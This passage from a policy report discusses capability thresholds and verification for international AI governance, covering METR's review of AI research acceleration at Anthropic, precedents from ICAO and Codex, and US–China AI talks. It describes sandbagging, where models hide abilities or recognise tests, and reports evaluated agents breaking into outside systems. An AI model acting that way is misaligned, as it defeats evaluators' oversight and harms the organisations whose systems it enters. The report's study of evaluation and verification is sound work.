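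METR also read the private version, which was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from one of the company's leading indicators that research was going 1.97 times as fast. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told the public more than "less than two".

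In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), she said that, from her reading of METR's findings and Anthropic's policy, it looked as though the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" had been crossed.

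METR released a second study the same day, on the situation in October. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, the finding AP (2026) reported. But they would not have been surprised if the pace were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. In the main analysis, the company's index rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Different assumptions about task difficulty gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. METR subjectively estimated that AI caused roughly 80 percent of the speed-up.

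Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is legitimate, because publishing the details could worsen the race that the threshold is meant to detect. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but conceded that the redactions made them harder to check. METR also relied on records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models itself.

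The difference between 1.97 and 2 is not meaningful when the plausible range runs from 1.3 to 3. The evidence was consistent with both a crossing and no crossing, as it is for the model that scores 46 percent, so the answer depended on who had the burden of proof. METR's reading is better suited to an early warning, because waiting for proof would delay the warning. The objection is that a company would soon ignore warnings issued at every plausible crossing. A modest first consequence, such as an outside review within a month, would make false alarms tolerable.

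According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also proposes laws that would require outside evaluators inside AI companies and set speed limits on AI that improves itself. Evaluators with an employee's access could at least test the models that METR only read about. A threshold that applied only on release would not have covered Anthropic's most capable model in November, which was unreleased and had an index score of 186.3, about seven points above the company's best public model.

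### What food toxicology has and AI testing lacks

When JECFA set its limit for ractopamine, it had a dose-response curve, though the data came from only six men. Their heart rates rose with the dose, so a smaller dose could reasonably be expected to have less effect. No such curve links AI test scores to harm. As a model's score on a virology test goes from 40 to 60 percent, the danger might rise steadily, or it might stay flat until the model can solve the one problem that stops most novices, and then jump.

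Without a curve relating capability to harm, evaluators also cannot derive a safety factor. Toxicologists can explain why they divide an animal result by 100, but there is no comparable rationale for halving a benchmark score. Evaluators can use past tests to justify a margin for weak elicitation, but that margin corrects the measurement and does not show how dangerous a correctly measured capability is.

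AI models may also underperform on tests, which testers call sandbagging. A developer could train a model to do badly on certain subjects, or the model might recognise a test and hold back without anyone having intended it. Animals in toxicology studies can't deliberately hide a substance's effects. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers strong hidden abilities unlikely in the company's models, but lists as limitations that such abilities might be greater, and that models might recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

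Making a test longer doesn't correct for a model that holds back. On a test of 10,000 tasks, the margin of error will be only about one percentage point, but the score will still understate the model's ability. Evaluators can train the model briefly on correct solutions and test it again, since a model that was hiding an ability may improve suddenly after a few examples. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors use such training to find abilities a company has deliberately obscured, though they note that some kinds of training data might make the concealment hard to reverse. The check also requires deeper access than most outside evaluators get.

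### A fixed number or a fixed procedure

A fixed number lets developers, who plan large training runs months ahead, know which duties will apply. A government can explain it to its parliament, and a rival can't change it unnoticed. But the number must remain a reliable indicator of capability, and the 10²⁶ threshold was becoming less reliable by the end of 2026.

Alternatively, governments could agree on a fixed procedure and revise the numbers on a schedule. The procedure would specify the harm to prevent, who writes the tests, how hard evaluators must try to elicit capabilities, who bears the uncertainty and how often a panel reviews the threshold. The panel might meet every six months, since Codex's usual pace would be far too slow for AI. New numbers could take effect unless a majority of governments objected, as ICAO's standards do.

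Whoever can revise a threshold can loosen it when it becomes inconvenient. In its August report, Anthropic assessed itself against its threshold for automated research and listed an updated version of that threshold among recent changes to its policy. The company may have had good technical reasons for the update, since its old tests had saturated. But a rival government would be unlikely to trust an explanation from the developer that the threshold restrains. A panel independent of developers should therefore make the revisions and publish its reasons. A looser threshold should apply only to models whose testing has not yet begun.

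Governments would also have to decide what happens when they can't agree on a new number. The effect of keeping the old one depends on the measure. A fixed compute threshold becomes laxer every year, because better algorithms let developers reach a given ability with fewer operations. Governments that wanted weak rules could therefore get them by blocking every revision. The agreement could prevent this by lowering the compute threshold by a set fraction each year unless members voted to keep it. A threshold based on a test score would hold steady for longer, as long as the questions stayed secret, and might even become too strict as defences improved. Keeping the old number is a reasonable default for that kind of threshold.

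## Arrangements the United States and China might accept

Any procedure for setting and revising a capability threshold needs a body to run it, and both the United States and China would have to accept that body. Codex, ICAO and ISO have all had bitter rivals as members, and their behavior there gives some idea of what the two governments might tolerate.

### Rivals inside the older bodies

ICAO began without the Soviet Union, one of the two superpowers. The Soviet Union accepted an invitation to the 1944 Chicago conference, then recalled its delegates before the opening because Spain, Portugal and Switzerland were attending. It joined only in November 1970, after other countries had been writing the standards for a quarter of a century. Until then it dealt with Western governments one at a time, and Pan Am and Aeroflot began flying between New York and Moscow in 1968 under a US-Soviet agreement.

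ICAO membership did not make the Soviet government open about its own conduct, but the members could still agree on a new rule while it was hiding evidence. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Soviet divers secretly recovered the flight recorders, so ICAO's investigators had to report without them, and Russia handed over the tapes only in 1993. The Soviet Union stayed in ICAO, and in May 1984 the Assembly unanimously adopted an amendment to the Chicago Convention against using weapons on civil aircraft in flight. It took 14 years for enough states to ratify the amendment.

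The People's Republic of China took over China's existing seat at ICAO in November 1971, when the Council recognised it as China's only representative, weeks after the UN General Assembly had done so. It began taking part in 1974. Taiwan lost its place and has never regained it, although its controllers manage busy airspace. Taiwanese officials attended the 2013 Assembly as guests of the Council's president but were not invited in 2016. A UN body for AI would probably exclude Taiwan too. This would be awkward because a Taiwanese company makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and any agreement that relied on counting chips would need that company's records.

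A great power can also be voted off a governing body. Russia used to hold one of the ICAO Council seats for states of chief importance in air transport. After invading Ukraine in 2022, it put hundreds of leased foreign aircraft on its own register without their owners' consent. That October it received 80 votes for a Council seat, six fewer than it needed. Russia called the result political but stayed in ICAO, and it ran again in 2025 and lost. The American and Chinese governments will both have noticed, and either would probably want a guaranteed seat in any body with power over frontier AI.

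China has gained influence in Codex by hosting committees. Since 2006 it has run those on food additives and pesticide residues, while the United States runs the one on veterinary drug residues, so each relies on the other to run fair meetings. China complained bitterly about the votes on growth promoters but kept its committees.

The United States remains a member of Codex, although its withdrawal from WHO, one of the two agencies that run Codex, took effect in January 2026. Codex admits any member of either FAO or WHO, and Trump's order that month to leave 66 other international bodies did not include FAO (or ICAO). The residues committee, which the United States hosts, met as planned in March. The withdrawal has reduced American influence in a less visible way, because WHO recruits JECFA's toxicologists and American delegates no longer have a say in the budget that pays for the toxicologists'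 meetings.

The Soviet standards body helped found ISO, and the People's Republic of China joined in 1978, but American export law has complicated cooperation there. In 2019 the United States added Huawei to a list of companies that cannot receive American technology without a licence, and some American firms became unsure whether their engineers could discuss draft standards with Huawei's. The Commerce Department changed the rule in 2020 to allow this. Joint AI testing would run into export law much sooner, since elicitation methods and test logs are more sensitive than most draft standards.

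Rival countries mostly stayed in Codex, ICAO and ISO because by leaving they would have lost influence over rules that their airlines and exporters had to meet. But none of these bodies asked a great power to limit a technology that it considered decisive for its security.

### What the two governments have said

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". In Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump also opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

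China's public position is nearly the opposite. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and offered Shanghai as its headquarters. At a conference in Shanghai a year later, Xi Jinping called for shared governance rules and technical standards. Li's proposal stresses help for developing countries, which are its natural supporters. But American officials could easily justify staying out of an organisation that China had founded and hosted.

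Despite these positions, the two governments have talked directly. They held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Xi then visited Washington. Before they met, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is" (Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi*, 2026). They still agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for AI incidents (Xinhua's *Urgent*, 2026).

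Nobody has said publicly what counts as an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted this on the day of the announcement, and it was still true in mid-November. EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026) that the governments had not said who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. It also cited Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

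Chinese negotiators seem to have wanted to fill this gap. People on the Chinese side described three aims for November to 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. Its article, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, lists a common way to classify and grade AI risks, rules on which incidents to report and how fast, and a larger role for other countries. The common classification is close to a shared threshold, since the two sides would have to agree on what counts as a "major risk" and which model behaviour amounts to a serious loss of control. The reporting rules include consequences for a government that fails to report.

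American aims overlapped with these. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But Secretary of State Marco Rubio told reporters the same day that there had been conversations at a technical level but "we don't have anything to announce", as IANS reported in *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026).

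The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen nine days later produced little that anyone could write into a standard. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC he and Xi both favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what that meant. The Chinese account of the meeting did not describe an agreed safety mechanism. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed humans should take part in any major military decision involving AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This promise is worthwhile, but it concerns military use of AI and does not limit what developers build.

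It is not publicly known whether the formal November round took place. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in Caixin by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, still described it on 24 November as due that month. Abiri argues that an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong, so the governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

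### Five possible designs

Researchers and officials have suggested several kinds of body that could administer a shared threshold. The ratings below are rough judgements of how well five designs would do if governments started on them now.

| Design | Acceptance by both powers | Standing with other states | Technical quality | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider evaluation network | Low for membership, fair for single exercises | Fair | High | Months |
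| UN body with an expert panel | China likely, United States very unlikely | High | Depends on access to models | Years |
| Certification of states | Low | Fair | Good on oversight, silent on particular models | Years |
| ISO standards | Good for methods, poor for thresholds | Fairly high | Good for methods | 18 to 36 months |
| Narrow US–China threshold | Low, but best for an actual limit | Low at first | Depends on verification | Months, if both leaders want it |

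### A wider evaluation network

The evaluation network could invite Chinese institutes into its joint tests. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, has suggested that US–China cooperation might start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* similarly predicts that technical channels between expert bodies will form one layer of a flexible arrangement that will take at least one to two years to emerge.

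The American government would probably oppose Chinese membership, because it says it takes part in the network partly to counter authoritarian influence. Other members might also share less if China joined. China also has no obvious body to invite. The Asia Society counts eight Chinese ministries, agencies and armed services with a stake in AI risk, as well as the China AI Safety and Development Association, and finds that none has clear authority to evaluate frontier models. If an American institute agreed on a result with a laboratory in Shanghai, Chinese regulators might not feel bound by it.

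These objections apply much less to a single joint testing exercise. Some Chinese companies, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, and some American ones release strong models that anyone can download, so institutes in both countries could test the same models and compare results. This would require no treaty and no change in the network's membership, but Chinese officials might reasonably refuse to keep using test specifications that others had written.

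### A UN body modelled on Codex

In a body modelled on Codex, scientists would assess what models can do and governments would decide where to set the threshold. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes an institution for each job: a commission to build scientific consensus, and a governance organisation that would set standards and might monitor whether states followed them. China has supported discussing an international AI institution within the UN since 2023. In 2024, the UN's advisory body on AI recommended a scientific panel, a policy dialogue and an exchange for AI standards, but did not propose a new agency.

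The UN has since created the panel and the dialogue, but the United States voted against appointing the panel's members. The United States would surely object more strongly to a body that could set thresholds. American officials would also worry about being outvoted under a voting rule like Codex's.

American policy towards the UN is less uniform than Kratsios's speech implies. The United States has stayed in Codex and ICAO, where standards help its exporters and airlines, and in 2024 it and China each co-sponsored the other's General Assembly resolution on AI. A new body might win some American support if it began with test methods that companies wanted to help them sell abroad. It would still take years to set up, and a rule that kept the two powers from being outvoted would weaken the equality that makes the UN attractive to other countries. The World AI Cooperation Organization would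 have most of the same problems, and Americans would also see it as Chinese.

### Certification of states

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that an international organisation certify countries. The organisation would set minimum standards for how governments oversee their civilian AI developers, audit governments against them, and certify the countries that pass. The scheme would not cover military AI. The proposal is modelled on ICAO's audit programme but adds penalties that ICAO lacks. Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and would restrict exports of inputs such as advanced chips to those countries.

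This design would spare rivals from inspecting each other's models, but its penalties are a problem. The main reward for certification would be access to chips, which the United States already withholds from China for strategic reasons. AsiaOne reports that three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the restrictions again and extended them to foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Chinese officials would have little reason to accept audits for a reward they did not expect to receive. Bessent also said that China had ordered few of the chips it was allowed to buy because it was trying to build its own.

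A defender of the scheme could answer that it should begin with other countries. States that want to host large data centres need American chips and have to reassure the American government about who uses them. An independent certificate might help them do that, and might be less humiliating than an American inspection. The scheme would then grow as ICAO's audits did, from a programme that large markets had reason to trust. But it would leave out the two countries whose developers matter most, perhaps for many years. The organisation would also need to protect its auditors from its elected members. Otherwise, a majority of states could withdraw a certificate from a country they disliked, much as a majority denied Russia a seat on ICAO's Council.

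### Standards through ISO

*Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) urged AI researchers to work through existing standards bodies, because an international standard can spread good practice across borders and build trust between countries and laboratories. ISO has an advantage over the other designs because American and Chinese experts already sit on its AI committee and vote on the same texts, so neither government would have to announce a concession to work through it.

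ISO has drawbacks besides its speed. Roberts and Ziosi found in their interviews that its committees are a poor place to decide how much risk the public should bear, and a national standards body cannot commit its government to restrain a developer. American officials also distrust Chinese influence on standards. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 accused Chinese companies of trying to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. But the plan called for the United States to counter that influence from within international bodies, so this distrust seems to give the government a reason to keep sending experts.

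ISO could usefully standardize how tests are run without setting the threshold. Good testing practice changes slowly enough for ISO's pace to be tolerable, and a standard would give the two governments a common vocabulary if they later negotiated a limit elsewhere. The US Commerce Department would probably have to clarify again that taking part in the standards work doesn't break export law.

### A narrow threshold, later opened to others

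Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison argued in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023) that the United States and China, as the two leading AI powers, should begin with each other and bring in other countries later. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is a useful precedent. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water after less than two weeks of final negotiations in Moscow. They then opened the treaty to all countries, and more than 100 signed within months. France and China refused, partly because the powers that wrote the treaty had already done the tests they needed, and both kept testing in the atmosphere for years.

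An AI agreement between two powers would provoke the same complaint. A badly chosen threshold would endanger other countries that had no part in choosing it. They might also suspect that the United States and China had set the threshold to hold back newcomers and spare their own companies. Opening the agreement to other countries later would help only if they could change it. A French or Indian government that could sign the agreement but not amend it would have good reason to stay out.

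The best reason to start with the United States and China is that an agreement without both would leave most of the danger in place. They could begin with incident reporting rather than a limit on development. They have already promised to tell each other about incidents, which requires them to define an incident. They could define it as a model gaining access, without permission, to a computer system outside its developer's control. This would be a modest capability threshold, because a model showing that it can do this would trigger a duty to act. The duty is only to notify the other government, so neither would give up any lead.

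Two cases from 2026 that would meet the definition suggest how it might work. Agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face that summer. In June another OpenAI model entered parts of an Australian health statistics service that were not open to the public, although OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records, according to EconoTimes. But the second case affected Australia, which a channel between Washington and Beijing would not include. The two governments could fix this without a new organisation by promising to warn any country whose systems were involved. This would require little of them and give other states a reason to support the channel.

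Agreeing to give notice of incidents is a much smaller commitment than agreeing to restrict the release of models. The two governments might next agree that developers must test a model for the ability behind such incidents before releasing it. Later, they might agree that developers must not release a model whose ability exceeds a certain level without stronger safeguards. The more demanding the requirement, the more each government would want proof that the other was complying.

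### What each side could check

The three powers left underground tests out of the 1963 treaty because distant instruments could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, and they could not agree on how many inspections to allow. They agreed to ban other tests because each could detect a violation from outside the others' territory.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and European researchers, looks for commitments on AI that would pass a similar test. It begins by turning broad goals into concrete claims that somebody can check. A statement that a company tested a named model before a named date might qualify, but a promise to develop AI safely would not. The paper describes three complementary approaches to verification, based on oversight, on proof and on infrastructure. The researchers conclude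 that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding practical arrangements acceptable to both sides will take further research and testing. This conclusion is modest, but it is useful because Chinese and American scholars reached it together.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) identify six largely independent ways to check compliance with rules on projects that use thousands of advanced chips. One uses security features built into the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three depend on people, including whistleblowers. They think states could eventually combine these methods so that anyone cheating would have to defeat several at once, but warn that much of the technology has yet to be built or tested against determined attackers.

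Oversight by people is the most mature option. Auditors can already read records and interview staff, as METR did at Anthropic. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that the EU, the United States and China all require some reporting by developers on their own systems, but adds that this does not replace outside checks. Inspections between rivals, however, create a risk of espionage. A Chinese auditor who could tell whether an American company was hiding a model would also learn a good deal about how the company works. Relying on whistleblowers avoids the need for foreign inspectors, but whistleblowing is much riskier in some countries than in others.

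Proof-based methods try to show that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it. For example, a developer could save copies of a model throughout training and give the other side a digital fingerprint of each copy and of the data used between copies. A fingerprint is a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file but cannot be used to reconstruct it. Later, inspectors would pick stretches of training at random, and a computer that both sides trusted would repeat them and check that the results matched.

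Inspectors would not have to repeat much of the training to catch a large deception. If a developer had falsified 1 percent of the stretches and inspectors checked 300 at random:

- Chance that all 300 are honest: 0.99³⁰⁰ = 4.9 percent
- Chance of finding at least one false stretch: 100 − 4.9 = 95.1 percent

If the developer had falsified only 0.1 percent, the inspectors would need to check about 3,000 for the same chance. Different chips also produce slightly different results from the same calculation, so the inspectors would need to decide how closely the results must match. The method tests only the training that a developer declares, so it cannot reveal a second model that the developer trained somewhere else.

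Infrastructure-based methods are meant to close that gap by monitoring the chips. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, outlines a scheme that combines simple verification hardware in each country's data centres with a shared data centre that both sides have inspected and that can run calculations without exposing private data. The report describes checking AI in mobile devices as less promising, especially in weapons, where the political obstacles are severe.

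The two countries would find it hard to trust the hardware. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the American chip company, to explain alleged security risks in chips it sold in China, after American politicians had called for chips that report their location. Nvidia said its chips had no back doors. China would be just as suspicious of a monitoring feature in an American-designed chip, whatever its purpose. Devices that the two countries designed together and attached from outside would be easier to accept, and would also work with the chips China is developing. Nobody has yet shown that such devices could withstand tampering by a state.

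A shared data centre could also help with capability evaluations. An American company could load a model that Chinese evaluators were not allowed to copy, the evaluators could load questions that the company was not allowed to read, and only the score would leave the building. This would protect the two secrets that make joint testing difficult. However, evaluators who could not read the test logs might fail to elicit a capable model's full abilities and report a low score, while reading the logs might teach them enough about the model to alarm its owner. The two governments would probably need to let a few evaluators read the logs inside the building and take nothing out.

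The methods therefore differ a good deal in what they could support today:

| Claim to check | Possible method | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| A government has reported every serious incident | Reports from victims and whistleblowers | Usable now, but incomplete |
| A developer tested a particular model | Fingerprint of the model, with records of the test | Technically simple, but rivals have no agreed procedure |
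| Evaluators tried hard enough | Reading logs and repeating part of the test | Usable now between countries that trust each other |
| Declared chips did only the declared work | Repeated calculations and devices attached to chips | Mostly research, untested at full scale |
| A country has no undeclared project | Chip sales records, satellite images, power use, whistleblowers | Partly usable, and weaker as training needs fewer chips |

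The last claim in the table is the hardest to check, and a limit on development depends on it. A large data centre is difficult to hide, but better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips a dangerous model requires. An agreement based on chip monitoring would therefore have to cover smaller sites each year, making it more expensive and more intrusive.

Incident reports are easier to start with because outsiders often know when something has happened. The Soviet government could hide the Korean airliner's flight recorders but not the aircraft's disappearance. Likewise, if an AI agent breaks into a company's systems, that company can report the incident even if the developer's government stays silent. No outsider witnesses an incident that stays within the developer's own network, so the two governments would still depend on an employee willing to report it.
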